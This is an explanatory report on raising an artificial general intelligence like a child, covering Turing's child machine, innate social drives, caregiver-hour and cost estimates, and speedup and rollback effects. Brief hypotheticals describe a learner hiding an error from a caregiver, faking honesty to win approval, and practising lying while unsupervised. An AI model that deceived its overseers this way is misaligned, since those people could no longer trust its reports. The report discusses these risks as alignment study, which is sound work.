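# What a childhood would mean for an artificial learner that is fast, copyable and resettable

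## What is the proposal to raise an artificial mind like a child?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that could learn and do more or less anything a capable person can. Whoever builds one will want it to have good values, but nobody knows how to guarantee that. People mostly acquire their sense of right and wrong while growing up among other people, so one family of proposals suggests that developers might be able to raise an artificial mind in a similar way. They would give it caregivers, company, correction and time, and let its values form alongside its skills.

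Nobody has raised an artificial mind like a child, so any claim about how one would turn out is inferred from children or from existing AI models, which are very different kinds of evidence. In this report, the learner is the artificial system that grows up, whether or not it is conscious. A caregiver is any person or system that responds to the learner in order to shape its values as well as its skills. A disposition is a stable tendency to want, judge or act in a certain way. The upbringing would have to produce dispositions more than knowledge.

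### Turing's child machine

The idea is about as old as the field. Turing (1950) described the imitation game, a test of whether a machine could pass for a person in typed conversation, and closed by asking how anyone could write a program good enough to play it. He estimated that sixty people working at his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day would need fifty years, even if they discarded nothing, so he wanted a quicker method.

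Turing suggested writing a program for a child's mind and educating it, rather than programming an adult mind directly. He observed that an adult mind results from its initial state at birth, its education, and other experience that nobody would call education. He hoped that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and he assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child. Experimenters would build one child machine, see how well it learned, alter it and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement replacing natural selection.

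Turing did not expect to copy a childhood exactly. The machine would have no legs, so nobody could ask it to fill the coal scuttle, and at school the other children would make fun of it. The case of Helen Keller persuaded him that missing limbs and senses need not matter much as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. He also saw that reward and punishment alone can do little, because a pupil with no other channel receives no more information than the number of rewards and punishments. The teacher therefore also needs an "unemotional" channel, such as a language for giving orders. He thought the teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside the pupil. Turing taught one simple child machine a few things, but he considered his methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

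### Instincts plus experience

The most developed modern version of the proposal rests on the opposite assumption to the notebook. Its author, Steven Byrnes, is a physicist turned AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AGI, a hypothetical AGI whose learning and motivation would work by methods like the human brain's. Byrnes, in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* (revised 2026), divides the brain into two parts. More than 90% of it by volume, including the cortex, learns from scratch, which means that its outputs are useless early in life and improve with experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has circuits that the genes specify, and it steers the learning part by sending it reward signals.

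Those signals come from innate drives, which are built-in sources of reward and discomfort, some of them social, that determine what experience can teach. In Byrnes's deliberately crude example, a squirrel and a human have vaguely similar learning machinery in the cortex, but the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the human's rewards social standing, so the two animals learn to do very different things. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* presents a related idea. Its writer has suggested since 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specific cost functions, each training some part of the cortex to learn what the animal needs.

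A drive is cruder than a value. A person builds the goal of getting out of debt from drives and learned concepts, and no circuit in the brainstem represents debt. The same goes for altruism. Genes supply some circuitry that makes helping people feel worthwhile to most of us, some of the time.

Byrnes thinks an AGI would need curiosity, at least early on, and perhaps an attraction to human faces and speech, but not compassion, guilt or a sense of fairness. His evidence is that high-functioning sociopaths understand the world perfectly well while apparently lacking some of the usual social instincts. Developers could also build in drives unlike any animal's, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. An AGI will have social instincts only if somebody works out how they function and persuades developers to include them.

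Byrnes therefore proposes, in a formula he calls somewhat oversimplified, that appropriate innate social instincts plus appropriate life experience produce an AGI with prosocial goals and values. The instincts need not be exact copies of human ones. Byrnes believes that the circuits behind compassion are separable from those behind schadenfreude, so developers could strengthen compassion and turn down schadenfreude. He expects side effects, however, and suspects that other good and bad drives may be impossible to separate.

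He has concentrated on two candidates, which he calls Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. With Sympathy Reward, the learner finds it rewarding when other people feel good, and with Approval Reward, when they feel good about the learner. Sympathy Reward alone might produce a machine that keeps everyone blissful on a heroin drip. Byrnes looks to Approval Reward to counter this by giving the learner pride, respect for what others want, and norms it has made its own. Approval Reward would also allow an upbringing to shape the learner's values, since someone who wants the good opinion of a person they admire tends to adopt that person's values.

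Byrnes acknowledges that a caregiver approves of a convincing appearance of honesty as well as honesty itself, and he thinks the appearance is easier to learn. He therefore leans towards growing honesty out of an innate dislike of being confused and relying less on anyone's approval. These ideas are sketches, and he lists many ways they might fail.

Developers can't simply look at how humans turn out, because the learner won't be like a human in every respect. It is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community, and its instincts will be an incomplete copy of human ones. Byrnes suggests, as a realistic hope, that researchers might come to understand the 20% of the circuitry responsible for 80% of human social behaviour. Developers would then need to know how instincts and experience combine to form moral intuitions, well enough to predict the effect of changing either one. Nobody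 has worked this out yet. Evidence from ordinary childhoods still helps, but developers need a reason to think each piece of it applies to the artificial learner.

### Why a loving family is not enough

The popular form of the proposal keeps the upbringing in a family but leaves out the instincts. The best-known reply is Yudkowsky's *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008). The title comes from a half-remembered television plot in which a captain pries off the lever that makes an alien ship dematerialise and finds that it also works on his own ship. A real lever would do nothing without the machinery behind it. Yudkowsky argues that kind parenting is like the lever, because it depends on machinery already in the child. People notice parenting because it varies from child to child, and overlook the machinery because practically every child has it.

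An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always grows a thick coat, because it also needs sensors for cold and a way to connect them to its fur. In the same way, a creature that becomes kind in response to kindness is more complicated than one that is kind regardless. Yudkowsky gives the example of a fish, which can't be raised as a Mormon because it lacks the machinery to respond to that upbringing. Even children do more than copy their surroundings, since those who grow up hearing a mixture of half-languages turn it into a creole with a real grammar. An AI whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips would keep that goal however lovingly it was raised.

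Byrnes gives similar examples. People have occasionally raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth in human families, with affection and firm boundaries, often with terrible injuries as the result. These cases are at least anecdotal evidence that a human upbringing depends on something human already in the learner. Byrnes's other example, a rock that acquires no values from being in a loving family, illustrates the logic of the argument.

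In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Viteri argues instead that training data and training procedure matter more for a capable AI than its hardware, architecture or learning algorithm. Networks that perform well tend to develop similar internal concepts (image classifiers, for example, repeatedly develop curve detectors). Viteri considers values to be made of concepts, and so expects competent minds to converge on values too, especially those that let large groups cooperate. Byrnes replied that a chess program placed in a family home would wander around until it found a board, then play against itself for the next ten years. It would have the same home and mother as a child without developing as the child does.

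If engineers gave an internal hunger signal to a system that learns purely by predicting what it sees and hears, the system would learn to ignore it, because the signal does not help to predict a video feed. The system would say "I'm hungry" only where it expected somebody else to say it. Viteri conceded that the programmer has to put something in, but maintained that a little would be enough.

The evidence on that narrower question has changed since 2008. Yudkowsky supposed that programmers would have to write each human-like response explicitly. Language models have since learned many such responses from text without anyone writing them in, and Viteri can fairly cite the human concepts inside GPT-4, which never had a body. So data can supply more of the machinery than Yudkowsky thought. This doesn't show that data can also supply the part that makes a caregiver's kindness matter to the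 learner, which the chess program and the paperclip maximiser both lack.

Careful advocates of raising an AGI in a family accept that it would also need instincts. In 2017, David Jilk and co-authors considered an AGI that imitates the essential computations of human cognition. They argued that, unlike with other kinds of AI, it is appropriate and even crucial to reason about its behaviour and safety as one would about a person's. They wanted to reverse-engineer human social instincts, install them, and only then raise the AGI in a loving family. They also suggested that its intelligence may not develop at all without drives that promote social interaction. If so, every capable brain-like AGI would have some social drives. But a drive to seek company is very different from a drive to be kind, and Byrnes's example of sociopaths suggests that intelligence does not require kindness.

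Byrnes thinks that raising an AGI in a family would probably work if it had the right instincts, though he doubts that this is necessary or practical. One of Jilk's co-authors has become more pessimistic and now calls the 2017 framing inadequate, even for a fairly human-like AGI. Human instincts are hard to reverse-engineer, so the machine probably won't have them. People who do have them behave well largely because of the society around them, which would not constrain an AGI in the same way. Even within that society, self-interest, convenient beliefs about the victims and fear for their own families have led ordinary people to go along with slavery and genocide. Better neuroscience might one day make it possible to reproduce human instincts, but society would still not constrain an AGI as it does people.

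### Language models and "model raising"

Developers of present language models first train a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, and the network absorbs whatever values the text carries. They then adjust it to behave well in conversation, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turns people's judgements of its answers into a training signal. This happens in big chunks before release, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, and praise during a later chat doesn't change the model itself. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, compare the late correction to putting lipstick on a pig. They propose "model raising", in which developers would rewrite the training text as the first-person experience of a single "I", who reads *Moby Dick*, hears about forestry from a kind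 grandfather, and meets simple definitions of honesty long before hard cases in journalism or medicine. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, connect this with Turing's child machine and add ethical rules that a computer can check. Their demonstration program ranks a lie that protects someone's life above the truth, because protection of life has priority 100 and truthfulness 50. When two actions tie, the program reports that its rules don't determine which to take.

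Both proposals use the idea of development but include little of the setting in which a child develops. The grandfather is a passage of text that another language model would most likely have written. Aydin and colleagues offer their ingredients as ideas to consider and report no test of them. Drechsler and Plump's program runs, but someone has to tell it whether a remark is a lie or a manipulation, which is much of what a growing mind has to learn.

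### What developers could do to a learner

Unlike today's language models, a brain-like AGI would learn continually, so its experiences would keep changing it after deployment. Its caregivers could keep influencing it, but so could everyone else it met. Byrnes therefore argues that the influence of its childhood may fade.

Continual learning changes the weights, the adjustable numbers in a neural network that store what it has learned. A checkpoint is a saved state of the learner from which developers can restart it. Suppose they save one on 1 May. Later that month the learner makes an error in a caregiver's accounts and hides it. She finds out, they talk it over, and by June the learner readily admits its mistakes. Its files now hold a record of the conversation, and its weights have changed too.

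A memory wipe would delete the record but leave the weights alone. The learner could no longer look up what happened, but it might still admit its mistakes. A rollback would reload the checkpoint of 1 May and return the whole learner, weights included, to its earlier state, so it would lose both the memory and the honest habit. The developers might also start a second copy in June and send one to work in a hospital and the other in a shipping office. A fork is the moment when the copies begin to have separate experiences. A merge would combine what both have learned into one learner at the end of the year.

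The memory wipe is the least clear-cut of these, because a brain-like learner would probably store some of its memory of events in its weights, as a brain does in its connections. Deleting files would then remove only part of what it remembered.

Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) follows people who spend years raising childlike software creatures, which their owners can copy, suspend or restore to an earlier state. It is a useful thought experiment about how these powers might affect an upbringing, but it is not evidence of how a real learner would turn out.

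A child lives at the same pace as its parents, but an artificial learner may have a speedup, the number of hours it lives through in one hour of clock time. Byrnes considers a speedup of a thousand possible. (Turing had already estimated that the parts of machines were about a thousand times as fast as nerve cells, and he regarded the extra speed as a margin of safety.) A learner could also exist in many copies, each with its own experiences after the fork. Developers could use a rollback to return a learner to an earlier state and try again, which no parent can do with a child. They could even return it to the start of a sensitive period, a stretch of development in which an experience has a larger or more lasting effect than it has later. Most children have at least one person who stays for years, but a learner might have no single lasting relationship, only employees working in shifts,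 a great many users, or other machines.

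## How much caregiver time does a human childhood contain, and could developers supply it?

Between birth and eighteen, a child is awake for an average of about 14 hours a day, or roughly 92,000 hours in total (14 × 365 × 18). An adult is responsible for the child during nearly all of those hours, but for most of them nobody is talking to the child or doing anything with them. Developers who wanted to give a learner as much caregiving as a child gets would first have to decide what to count. The total is lowest if they count only speech addressed to the child, higher if they count time when care is an adult's main activity, and highest if they count every hour with an adult within call. The highest total is about twenty times the lowest.

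### Being spoken to: about 4,300 hours

Some of the lowest figures for one-to-one speech to children come from the Tsimane, who farm and forage in lowland Bolivia. In *Child-Directed Speech Is Infrequent in a Forager-Farmer Population*, Cristia, Dupoux and colleagues (2019) used notes from observers who sat with groups of households in six villages and recorded every half hour what each person was doing. In 1,546 observations of babies under one, somebody was talking one to one with the baby 18 times, which works out to 0.7 minutes an hour. The rate hardly changed until age four, then rose to about two minutes an hour between four and eight and about four minutes between eight and eleven. That last figure is close to what other people in the same households received.

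If these rates hold for all 14 waking hours, and the four minutes per hour continue until age eighteen, which the study did not cover, the first four years contribute about 240 hours, the next four about 680, and the last ten about 3,400. The total is a little over 4,300 hours. Adults did most of the talking to children under three, but other children did most of it after that, so a Tsimane childhood may contain only about 2,000 hours of adults talking to the child one to one.

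The observers classed talk to a group as undirected, so the true figure for directed talk could be somewhat higher. Older studies found six minutes an hour among !Kung hunter-gatherers and ten in middle-class Boston, but the researchers counted a whole five-second stretch if it contained any speech, which raises their numbers.

Recordings avoid some of these problems. For *A cross-linguistic examination of young children's everyday language experiences*, Bunce, Soderstrom and colleagues (2024) took day-long recordings of 69 children under about three, from five language groups. Annotators marked whom each speaker was addressing in randomly chosen clips, because picking out the lively moments would overestimate how much speech children hear in a day. The children heard an average of 3.66 minutes of speech addressed to them per hour, ranging from none to just over ten minutes for individual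 children. Over 92,000 hours, the average rate would give about 5,600 hours of such speech, and the highest about 15,500.

How much societies differ is less clear than the Tsimane figures suggest. *A systematic review suggests marked differences in the prevalence of infant-directed vocalization* (Cristia, 2022) found higher rates in urban populations than in rural ones, but Bunce and colleagues found few differences between their five groups, partly because of how many people were around. Children on Rossel Island in Papua New Guinea had six other talkers nearby on average, against fewer than two in North America, so each person could say less to the child without the child hearing less overall. Many of those talkers are children. *Children Learn Best From Their Peers* reports 3.9 minutes of directed speech an hour among the Shipibo-Konibo, of which 1.8 minutes came from other children.

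### Being looked after: about 17,000 hours

Time-use surveys count care whether or not anyone is speaking. For the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), interviewers asked roughly 6,100 people in 2025 what they had done the day before. Adults living with a child under six spent 2.3 hours a day on childcare as their main activity, and those in households where the youngest child was six to seventeen spent 47 minutes. At those rates, two adults would provide about 10,100 hours in a child's first six years and 6,900 in the next twelve, or 17,000 altogether.

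These are adults' hours, so they suit a wage bill but are a slightly misleading measure of what the child gets. When both parents bathe a baby for an hour, the survey records two hours, and when one parent plays with two siblings for an hour, it records one. The total also includes physical care, which a learner without a body would not need. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average hours per day parents spent caring for and helping household children*, parents with a child under six report about an hour a day of physical care, 35 minutes of play and four minutes of reading. Leaving out the physical care would also remove some conversation, because parents talk to children while washing and feeding them.

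The 17,000 hours don't include school. If school takes 1,000 hours a year for thirteen years, each pupil's share of the teacher in a class of 25 is only about 520 hours, which hardly changes the total. A learner with no classmates would need all 13,000 hours, which would raise the middle total to 30,000. Pupils who share a teacher do wait a good deal, however. In recordings for *The preschool classroom linguistic environment*, children interacted with their teachers for 36% of the time on average.

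### Having someone there: up to 92,000 hours

Adults do much of their childcare while doing something else, such as cooking or watching television. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calls this secondary childcare. Adults with a child under six at home do about 4.2 hours of it on a weekday and 7.7 on a weekend day. Adding care that is the adult's main activity brings the total to about 7.5 hours a day for each adult, or 15 for two, which is slightly longer than the child is awake. The 92,000-hour figure is a reasonable ceiling, which assumes one adult is within call at every waking moment. No real childhood reaches it, because the two adults' hours overlap and teenagers spend a lot of time out of anyone's sight.

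The societies with the least talk may come close to this ceiling in the early years. Tsimane mothers carry their babies in slings while they work. *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* reports that Tseltal Maya mothers in Mexico said they carried their babies for most of the day and took them off only to sleep and bathe. These babies hear very little speech meant for them but are almost never alone. The small amount of speech therefore means that a childhood needs little caregiver time only if presence doesn't matter, and the studies of speech can't settle whether it does.

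### How much of this does a child need?

Children grow into competent adults at every level of direct attention that researchers have recorded. David Lancy's *The Anthropology of Childhood* concludes that adults rarely pass on culture by direct teaching, and that when they do teach, they are mostly managing the child's behaviour rather than teaching the skills it needs to survive. *Early language experience in a Papuan community* reports that Tseltal children heard about a third as much directed speech as the estimate for North American children, yet reached the usual milestones for first words and first word combinations. In an eye-tracking test, 21 Tseltal babies with an average age of eleven months already understood many common nouns. Scientific American's *Parents in a Remote Amazon Village Barely Talk to Their Babies* reports that Tsimane children seem to develop language slightly late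 but grow up to be capable members of the community, and many become bilingual.

Hearing little speech early in life may still be a disadvantage. *Infant-directed input and literacy effects on phonological processing* reports that Tsimane children and adults scored lower at repeating made-up words than people in earlier studies elsewhere. We would expect this if early speech builds a lasting skill at handling sounds, but the studies differ in many ways.

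The largest study, *Everyday language input and production in 1,001 children from six continents* (Bergelson, 2023), analysed more than 2,500 day-long recordings of children under about four in twelve countries. Many studies of this kind use LENA, a small recorder that sits in a pocket on the child's chest, with software that sorts the sound into categories such as adult speech, child speech and television. The study also found that for every 100 adult vocalisations children heard per hour, they produced 27 more themselves, as Medical Xpress' *Study analyzes what babies hear, say on six continents* (2023) reports. The mother's education made no significant difference. The link between adult and child vocalisations is a correlation, and some of it could run the other way, since a baby who babbles a lot gives adults more to answer.

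Children can also learn from speech that isn't meant for them. Bunce and colleagues found that children could hear about ten minutes an hour of speech addressed to adults, nearly three times the amount addressed to them. In preliminary work described in Scientific American, the psychologist Laura Shneidman found that Mayan children remembered new information from both kinds of speech, while American children did better when someone spoke to them directly. She warns American parents against talking to their children less, because what works depends on what a child has learned to pay attention to. A caregiver who hardly speaks to a learner might therefore suit only one that has grown used to watching and listening.

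These studies measured language or general competence, not how much attention a child needs to become honest or kind, which is what developers would be paying for. A Tsimane childhood suggests that 2,000 hours of adult conversation can be enough for a creature that has human innate drives and grows up in a village with its mother nearly always there. A learner with an incomplete copy of those drives might need more hours, or might not benefit from any number of them. The minimum is therefore unknown, and developers would have to budget for a range.

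### What would it cost?

A quarter of full-time American workers with one job earned $840 a week or less in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. For a 40-hour week that is $21 an hour, a reasonable figure for a low wage. AI companies already pay more than this for people to teach their models. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (roughly, "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, mentions an advertisement for copywriters from $45 an hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters offer a civil rights lawyer as much as $400 an hour.

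| Caregiving for one learner | Hours | At $21 an hour | At $45 an hour | At $400 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech addressed to the child, at Tsimane rates | 4,300 | $90,000 | $190,000 | $1.7 million |
| Two adults' main-activity care, at American rates | 17,000 | $360,000 | $770,000 | $6.8 million |
| One adult within call at every waking moment | 92,000 | $1.9 million | $4.1 million | $37 million |

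These figures cover only wages. A developer who hired through an agency would also pay the agency's margin, and someone would have to select and supervise the caregivers.

The first learner probably won't turn out well. Turing expected experimenters to try one child machine after another, and a hundred attempts at $45 an hour would cost $77 million at the middle total or $410 million at the ceiling. If developers raise one learner and copy it after it has grown up, the copies need no further childhood. The cost multiplies only if each copy is raised separately. A thousand separate upbringings would cost $770 million at the middle total or $4.1 billion at the ceiling, and a million would cost $770 billion or $4.1 trillion.

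Mercor, the company behind the copywriting work, was founded in 2023 and recruits lawyers, doctors, writers and other professionals to write and grade training material for AI developers. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in the whole of 2025, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. About 91% of the first-half revenue came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, or about $410 million in those six months. At $45 an hour, that would pay for about nine million hours, enough for more than 500 childhoods at the middle total or about 100 at the ceiling.

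Spending is also rising quickly. Lazarus (2026) reports in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* that by July Mercor was claiming $2 billion in annual recurring revenue. Investors valued the company at $10 billion in October 2025 and $20 billion in November 2026. Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI are in the same business.

Developers could afford a single upbringing on every one of these estimates, even if lawyers did all of the work, and they could afford a hundred at ordinary trainers' rates. A thousand separate upbringings at the middle total would cost less than the roughly $1.3 billion that Mercor's contractors would earn in a year at the July rate. At the ceiling they would cost three times that sum, which is a lot but not absurd for an industry of this size.

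Developers cannot currently afford to have people raise a million learners separately. Even if the learners grew up at a human pace and developers spread the wages over eighteen years, the middle total would be $43 billion a year, more than thirty times what Mercor pays out. The Tsimane total at the lowest wage would still be $90 billion altogether. To give a million learners separate childhoods, developers would need something cheaper than human caregivers for most of the hours.

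### Caregivers who stay

Developers could buy the hours more easily than they could find people who will stay for years. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so one person could supply the middle total by working slightly less than half-time for eighteen years. The ceiling equals about 46 years of full-time work, which is longer than most careers. At least three people would have to work in rotation to supply it within one eighteen-year childhood.

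The market for human trainers offers nothing like this. 凤凰网's feature describes Katya, a pseudonymous out-of-work writer who joined several hundred other people on a Mercor project. They invented questions that users might ask a chatbot, wrote ideal answers, and listed in detail what made them ideal. Nobody told Katya whose model the work was for, and the managers spoke only of "the client". The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. Mercor's next offer reached her on a Sunday evening, with an induction call 45 minutes after she signed.

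The arrangement suits the work, since a model's training hardly depends on which stranger graded an answer. It also produces plenty of hours. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, puts Mercor's network at more than five million experts, of whom about 30,000 work in a given week by the company's count. The contractors' earnings, divided among those 30,000, average about $520 a week each, which is roughly twelve hours of work at $45 an hour. Most of them are fitting extra work around the rest of their lives.

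Developers could offer caregivers long contracts, pensions and bonuses for staying, but they couldn't make a caregiver still care about the learner in its twelfth year or turn down a better job. If a learner can do without a lasting caregiver, developers need only supply the hours of care. Otherwise, a thousand separately raised learners would need a thousand people willing to commit for eighteen years, about the staff of a large hospital department or a small university. A million learners would need a million such people, a fifth of everyone registered with Mercor.

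## What happens when the child thinks a thousand times faster than its parents?

The wage bill for a childhood depends on how many hours people spend with the learner. Its calendar length is a separate matter, because a learner need not live at a human pace. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI might get through twenty years of experience in about a week.

### Where the thousandfold figure comes from

Byrnes compares a silicon chip, which might switch every half a nanosecond, with a neuron, where his low-confidence impression is that most operations have a time accuracy of about five milliseconds. That would make the chip ten million times as fast. A brain makes up for its slow parts by using billions of them at once, and software may be much worse at dividing up the work. But even if software were ten thousand times worse, it would still run a thousand times faster than a brain. At that speed,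 the learner would live through twenty years in just over seven days.

He adds that the real figure could be much lower, or even higher. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he estimated that a human-level AGI needs at most 10^14 operations a second, about what one high-end gaming graphics card could do at the time. He gave 75% odds that a single gaming PC could run such an AGI at human speed. These are Fermi estimates, rough calculations meant only to get the power of ten right. His biggest doubt is that researchers might miss some important principle the brain uses and make up for it with more computation.

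Running a learner at human speed on one card is still a long way from running it a thousand times faster. A developer with a thousand cards could run a thousand learners at human speed much more easily than one learner a thousand times faster, because many steps in a train of thought have to wait for the step before. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* raises this objection using language models. On the hardware it considers, a large matrix multiplication (the basic operation in a neural network) took at least 100 microseconds to run efficiently, and a typical model needed about 200 of them in sequence to produce each token. That comes to 20 milliseconds a token, or 50 tokens a second, regardless of the chip's clock speed. Clock speed remains a poor guide to speed of thought, although specialised chips have since gone well past that rate.

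A thousand is a round number used here to work out consequences. At that speedup, a caregiver who takes one second to reply keeps the learner waiting for about 17 minutes of its own time. If she glances at her phone for five seconds, she misses almost an hour and a half of its life. If she sleeps for eight hours, she is away for about eleven months of its time.

### How long the upbringing would take

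Suppose that developers slow the learner to a human pace whenever it is with people and run it at full speed the rest of the time. Let L be the total hours it lives through, H the hours it spends with humans, and s the speedup. Several copies could also talk to different people at the same time, with developers pooling the lessons afterwards, so let c be the number of parallel conversations. (Whether developers could really pool the lessons is a question for the later section on merging.) The clock time T is then:

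T = H/c + (L − H)/s

The H/c term is the time spent with people, which a faster chip can't shorten. The other term is the time for everything else, divided by the speedup. If L is 175,000 hours, s is 1,000 and H is 5,000 hours (a little more than the Tsimane total for speech addressed to a child), then with one conversation at a time, T is 5,000 + 170 hours, or about 215 days. The table also covers the two higher totals from the previous section.

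| Hours with humans | One conversation at a time | Ten at once | A hundred at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 215 days | 28 days | 9 days |
| 17,000 | 715 days | 77 days | 14 days |
| 92,000 | 10.5 years | 387 days | 42 days |

People are the bottleneck in nearly every case. In the 215-day upbringing, the learner spends 97% of the clock time in conversation, and it grows up only about 34 times as fast as it would at a human pace. Better hardware would hardly help. Raising the speedup from a thousand to ten thousand would save six days. Cutting it to a hundred would add only about two months, so developers who want human contact have little use for the extreme speeds that cause most of the trouble. (Computer engineers know this kind of limit as Amdahl's law.)

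The table also holds only if someone talks to the learner day and night. Developers could arrange this with shifts, but one caregiver working full time would need two and a half years to supply 5,000 hours.

### Why timing matters to a baby

Research on babies suggests a reason to slow the learner down. Babies learn from the timing of a response as well as its content, so a learner that ran at full speed and read its caregiver's good advice whenever a message arrived might lose what it could have learned from the timing.

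Psychologists call a response contingent if it depends on what the baby has just done. In *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning* (2008), Goldstein and Schwade asked mothers of 9.5-month-olds to speak to their babies either in answer to their babbling or at moments unrelated to it. Babies who heard contingent speech quickly reshaped their babbling to follow patterns in what they heard, and the other babies did not. The review *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* adds that babies whose mothers answered with full vowels produced more full vowels, while babies whose mothers answered with words that alternated consonants and vowels produced more consonant-vowel syllables. The babies picked up the form of their mothers' speech but not its particular sounds.

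This was an experiment, so we can attribute the difference to the timing itself, at least for babbling over a short session. Evidence about longer effects is weaker. *Narrowing Perceptual Sensitivity to the Native Language in Infancy* reports that six-month-olds who had highly contingent exchanges with their mothers already seemed attuned to the sounds of their own language. But mothers who respond promptly may differ from other mothers in many other ways, which could explain the result.

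The well-timed response needn't come from a person. In *Did I just do that?*, researchers gave thirty babies aged six and a half months an app that put shapes on a screen when they made a sound, and another thirty a similar display that didn't respond to their sounds. The babies with the working app learned in five minutes that their sounds produced the shapes. In *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption*, babies made more and more sounds over three minutes with a non-human agent that imitated them.

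Babies also notice when the responses stop. *Effects of Gahvora Cradling on Learning, Motor Behavior, and Expression of Affect* describes three-month-olds in Tajikistan who had learned to move a mobile by kicking. When the researchers disconnected it, the babies' unhappy noises increased sharply. In the still-face procedure, a parent plays normally with a baby, then looks at the baby blankly without responding, then resumes playing. *A break in parental interaction does not affect the temporal dependency* reports that babies look at the parent less and become unhappier during the blank phase, and recover only partly when play resumes. By four months, babies react in much the same way to a video, recorded a little earlier, in which their mother smiles and talks but doesn't respond to them.

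Even a one-second delay can make babies look at their mothers less. Henning and Striano, in *Early sensitivity to interpersonal timing*, had mothers and babies interact over a two-way video link. Babies of three and six months looked at their mother 58% of the time when she was live, but 42% of the time when the researchers delayed her picture and voice by one second. The babies smiled and made sounds about as much in both cases, so the delay apparently did not spoil their good mood. The mothers did not change their behaviour when the researchers delayed the baby's picture and voice instead.

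Parents usually respond to a baby within one or two seconds, and Henning and Striano cite an older finding that babies need a result within about three seconds to connect it with what they did. If a learner had the same three-second window, a parent's ordinary reactions would be quick enough only up to a speedup of between 1.5 and 3. At a speedup of a thousand, the parent would have to respond within three milliseconds. A smile held for two seconds would last 33 minutes for the learner, so any caregiver's face would look still to it.

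This evidence concerns babies who can't yet talk. Older children can wait for an answer, and adults have kept up friendships by letter. The evidence therefore applies mainly to the earliest part of an upbringing, and only if developers give the learner drives that make it look for a response as a baby does.

### Why delay is a problem for any learner

Even a learner without human-like drives would have to work out which of its actions a caregiver is reacting to, which AI researchers call the credit assignment problem. Suppose the learner makes an unkind remark and the caregiver frowns one second later. A child would have done almost nothing else in that second. A learner at full speed would have lived through about 17 minutes, and if it does something new every ten seconds, about a hundred other acts would separate the remark from the frown.

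Rats also have trouble learning from delayed rewards. In *Hippocampal lesions facilitate instrumental learning with delayed reinforcement but induce impulsive choice*, researchers rewarded rats for pressing a lever either at once or after 10 or 20 seconds, and the rats learned more slowly the longer they had to wait. Damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, reduced the effect of the delay, although the damaged rats pressed less than healthy ones when the reward was immediate. How much a delay hinders learning therefore depends partly on how the learner's memory works, and developers could try to design a learner that handles delays better.

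The results for babies are mixed. Reeve, Reeve and colleagues (1992) note that three earlier studies had failed to teach babies with a reward that came three seconds late. But in *The effects of immediate versus delayed reinforcement on infant operant learning*, Duarte (2002) used coloured lights, music and a moving puppet to reward babies for kicking a panel. All but one of them learned even when the reward came five seconds late, though they seemed to learn faster when the reward was immediate. So the three-second window is not a hard limit, and the calculation based on it is only a rough guide.

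An artificial learner has one large advantage over a rat, because developers can keep an exact record of what it did and attach the feedback to the right act. They already do this when they train language models on people's ratings of answers the models wrote days before. Once the learner understands language, the caregiver can also tell it what she objects to.

That lets the learner work out what the frown was for, but it doesn't affect what the learner does while it waits. If it discovers at the parent's bedtime that a small lie gets it out of trouble, it has eleven months of its own time to practise lying before she comes back.

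### Slowing down, pausing and running alone

The simplest remedy is to slow the learner to a human pace during contact, as the formula assumes. The learner could not notice the slowdown, since the same computations would happen in the same order. Training would take longer, but little hardware would sit idle, because the chips could do other work between the learner's computations.

Developers could instead pause the learner between replies. It would think at full speed, answer, and then stop until the caregiver responded, so her replies would always seem immediate to it. Chatbots already work this way. After replying, the model computes nothing for that conversation until the next message arrives. Pausing also saves the caregiver a little time because she never has to wait for the learner to think, though she still has to listen, think and talk at her own speed.

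Pausing the learner between turns suits written messages better than play. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* describes how mothers and four-month-olds adjust their faces, voices and gaze to each other from second to second, and neither waits for the other to finish. A caregiver can't do this with a learner that freezes during her turn. The learner would also never experience her hesitating before an answer, and a child can often learn something from a hesitation.

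Overnight, though, a pause works very well. The learner stops when the caregiver leaves and starts again when she returns, so it doesn't experience the night as eleven months without her.

The learner still has to fit in its time away from people. With 5,000 hours of contact in a life of 175,000 hours, it spends 34 hours away from people for each hour with them. At full speed those 34 hours take two minutes. If a caregiver talked to the learner for an hour and then went to make a cup of tea, it would have had nearly a day and a half to itself by the time she came back. That gap is much more manageable than eleven months, and it might even be useful, since the learner could practise what they had just talked about and come back with questions.

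A child usually has people nearby even when nobody is talking to it, but the fast learner would spend 97% of its life with nobody in sight. If an adult's presence matters as well as conversation, developers would also have to count the hours when an adult is nearby but not talking as human contact, which leads to the ten-year upbringing in the table's bottom row. The remaining option is to run the learner fast only for things that don't need other people, and someone would have to decide what those are.

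### The hothouse

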